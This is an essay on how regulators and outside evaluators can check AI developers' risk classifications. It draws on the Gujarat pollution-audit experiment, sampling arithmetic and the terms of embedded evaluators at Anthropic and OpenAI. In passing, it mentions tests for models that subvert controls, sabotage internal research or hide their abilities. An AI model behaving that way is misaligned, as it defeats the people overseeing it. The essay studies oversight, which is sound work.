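Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

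The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. And if plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business, even with some repeat checks.

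Each year about 30 percent of the plants in the new system submitted no audit, much as before, although some may not have been required to. Better auditors cannot correct declarations that are never made, and missing declarations were also the main problem with New York's hiring law.

### What AI audits lack

AI audits lack the three main protections used in Gujarat. Frontier developers choose their own outside evaluators rather than having an authority assign them, no common fund pays the evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats a random share of their tests. Some evaluators, however, refuse payment from the companies they assess.

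Random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy in AI because few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Each assessor may also need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its systems, and reassigning assessors every year would waste much of that knowledge.

Repeat checks would be easier to introduce, because they require only a second evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when its test of the Astra models supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. In Gujarat, however, the second team used the same equipment and procedures as the first. A second evaluator could offer only another opinion on whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring this.

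For a system under the EU AI Act, a second official can read the same documents and try the same product. If the two officials often disagree, the authority learns that its standard is unclear, even if neither official has made an obvious mistake.

### How many systems to audit

Suppose companies have declared thousands of AI systems low-risk, and a regulator audits *n* of them at random and finds none misclassified. If a share *p* of all the declared systems is actually high-risk, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*, because any higher share would make that chance smaller than 5 percent.

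After 100 clean audits, the upper limit is 3 percent, because an error rate that high would produce 100 clean results only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 300 clean audits it is 1 percent. The limit rises if the regulator finds errors:

| Under-classified systems found | Upper limit after 100 audits | Upper limit after 300 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
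| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |

The number of systems on the market hardly affects these limits, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A small authority can therefore learn a lot from 300 audits. But 1 percent of 50,000 systems would still be 500 systems without the required safeguards.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, the upper limits double, so 300 clean audits would rule out only error rates above 2 percent. The regulator also needs a complete list to sample from, which the EU's register will not provide.

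### Why a regulator needs both kinds of check

Random audits are an inefficient way to find wrong classifications. Suppose a register lists 10,000 exempted systems, of which 300 (3 percent) are really high-risk, and the authority can afford 400 checks. Suppose also that 30 percent of the systems it finds suspicious turn out to be misclassified:

| How it uses the 400 checks | Errors found | What it learns about the overall error rate |
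|---|---|---|
| All random | About 12 | About 3%, give or take 2 points |
| All targeted | About 120 | Only a minimum |
| 100 random, 300 targeted | About 93 | Probably between 1% and 9% |

The mixed approach finds most of the errors that purely targeted checks would find and also gives a rough error rate. An authority that repeats it every year can combine the random results and see whether companies are becoming more accurate.

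Random audits can also show where the authority's suspicions are wrong. In Australia, where officials check about one in 85 questionnaire ratings, a few random audits of G-rated games would show how many violent ones the targeted checks miss. Random audits would deter developers who have learned what officials look for, because in the deterrence model a fine has no effect on a developer who can't be caught.

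This arithmetic helps little with frontier models, because there are too few of them and they are not independent draws. One company's models share staff, training methods and tests, so a single oversight could affect all of them. A regulator therefore has to examine each important model in depth, which requires access to information inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) puts their number at six. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This was a real concession, because the terms of Jurkovic and colleagues' earlier review of Anthropic's misalignment argument had let the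 company block publication.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Their terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic can remove non-public information | METR publishes its risk assessments without a company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert controls | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
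| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets the priorities | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | METR publishes its own findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more access | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | One report, covering only released models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

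OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask for a delay before publication. The principles it published for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems first, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend for a finding that a model already in use belongs in a higher tier.

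### Who pays

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But it has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore has a lot of business to lose if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorates.

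Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet. In principle, a pool would be simple to set up. Developers could pay a levy based on their revenue or computing spending, and an independent body could use it to hire evaluators, as the common fund did in Gujarat.

METR relies on donations but also uses model access and tokens that AI companies provide. Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

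An evaluator that takes no fee may still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not settled, and OpenAI could lose interest after a harsh report. There is no sign that this has influenced Transluce. Plants in Gujarat could also drop an auditor they disliked, until random assignment removed that threat.

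### Who chooses what to examine

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Its staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this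 kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

These limits matter because an evaluator with a narrow scope can check the evidence it receives but may not know what is missing. For example, Anthropic's search for hacking incidents missed some transcripts, and the company discovered this only when staff were gathering material for METR. An evaluator that had asked for a fixed set of documents might never have prompted that discovery.

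Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Goodfire's findings could still make OpenAI's models safer, but they would give the public less reason to believe the company's ratings.

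### Who can publish the evidence

Deeper access has so far come with more redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) found five redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought none concealed much of public importance. In November, after METR had investigated far more thoroughly, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator who sees more confidential information can reach a better conclusion, but readers have to take more of that conclusion on trust.

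The evaluators have tried to limit the damage by negotiating the right to tell readers about the existence of information they cannot publish. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

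Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. This is a serious restriction because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months, and some of the dangers that thresholds cover, such as sabotage of the company's own research, can arise during that time. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody with authority over the company will see them.

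One evaluator can also assess several companies in the same way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Assessing developers in the same way makes it easier to notice when one developer's evidence is weaker than its competitors'.

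### Public registers and official confirmation

A public register helps outsiders find companies that have claimed the wrong tier. A competitor, customer or journalist can compare an entry with the company's advertising, and an authority can check a random sample of entries. Registering takes little extra work, because the company must already have chosen a tier. The main objection is that a register omits companies that never declared a tier, so a long list of cautious companies might be mistaken for evidence of good compliance.

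State confirmation of a developer's classification, which South Korea and Vietnam offer, would catch honest misunderstandings of the rules. It takes officials' time and may delay a product. If the authority publishes its answers, with trade secrets removed, other companies can use them as precedents, which would help with the lack of rulings under the AI Act.

The main objection to voluntary confirmation is that companies can avoid it by not asking. Making it compulsory would solve this, but harmless products would be delayed while they waited for review. The official would also usually start from the company's own description of its system. If that description is false, the state may confirm the wrong tier and give the company a defence when someone later discovers the mistake.

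### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for private regulators. The government would set the goals and license the regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, took up a similar idea. Its first draft would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

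Licensed verifiers could catch weak tests and poor reasoning that a government office lacks the expertise to recognise. Developers would pay the verifiers, but the government would still need enough experts to supervise them. However, developers could choose the most lenient verifier. Gujarat had a similar arrangement before the experiment, with licensed auditors competing for the plants' business, and 29 percent of audits falsely reported compliance. If certification gave developers a legal defence, a lenient certificate would be even more valuable. The government could reduce the problem by assigning the verifiers itself and repeating some of their checks, but this would weaken the market by giving developers less choice.

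Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the model is. They would keep readers from mistaking a brief review for a thorough one. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low in both October and November, but it had only the company's internal report in October and extensive other private data as well in November.

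Higher levels cost more because auditors must stay longer and see more. They also depend partly on methods that nobody has perfected, including ways to detect a model that hides its abilities. The main objection is that companies may advertise a high level as if it were a safety rating. A careful audit can conclude that a model is dangerous, but customers would not learn this from a label with only "level 3" on it.

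### Whistleblowers

Employees are the people most likely to know that a developer has deliberately declared the wrong tier, because they may have seen the test result or been in the meeting. But they may not speak up. At Boeing, apparently nobody told the FAA about the simulator test that went badly.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But the ban covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Placing a model in too low a tier may be reckless without being illegal, especially if the company wrote the tier's definition. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive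 protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Protecting whistleblowers costs the state little compared with a staff of auditors, though someone has to investigate the reports. The main objection is that employees can report only what they know, so if a company's tests miss a dangerous ability, they have nothing to report. Some reports will also be mistaken or too vague to act on. And a legal ban on dismissal does not protect an employee from colleagues' resentment or a damaged career.

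Whistleblowing would work better alongside embedded evaluators who can talk to staff freely, because an employee who would never write to the attorney general might still tell an evaluator which test to look at. That is a good reason to object to OpenAI's list of approved employees, even if the company drew it up to protect confidential information.

### Tests by government institutes

A government institute can catch an ability that the developer's own tests missed or understated. It doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it can give models from competing companies the same test. Running the tests can be cheap, as it was for the Astra models. The larger expense is employing specialists who can build a realistic network for models to attack, and a harder one once they beat it.

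The main objection is that an institute may depend on developers for early access to their models. A developer that expects a bad result could delay access, limit it to a weaker version or refuse it. The European Commission has more leverage, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluation. A government may also be reluctant to publish an alarming result if it wants its country's AI companies to succeed or wants to use the model's hacking abilities itself.

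An institute also needs to test a model before the developer makes the decision that the test is supposed to check. The UK institute's December results supported a rating that OpenAI had already published. If they had shown the rating was too low, customers would already have been using the model with weaker safeguards than it needed.
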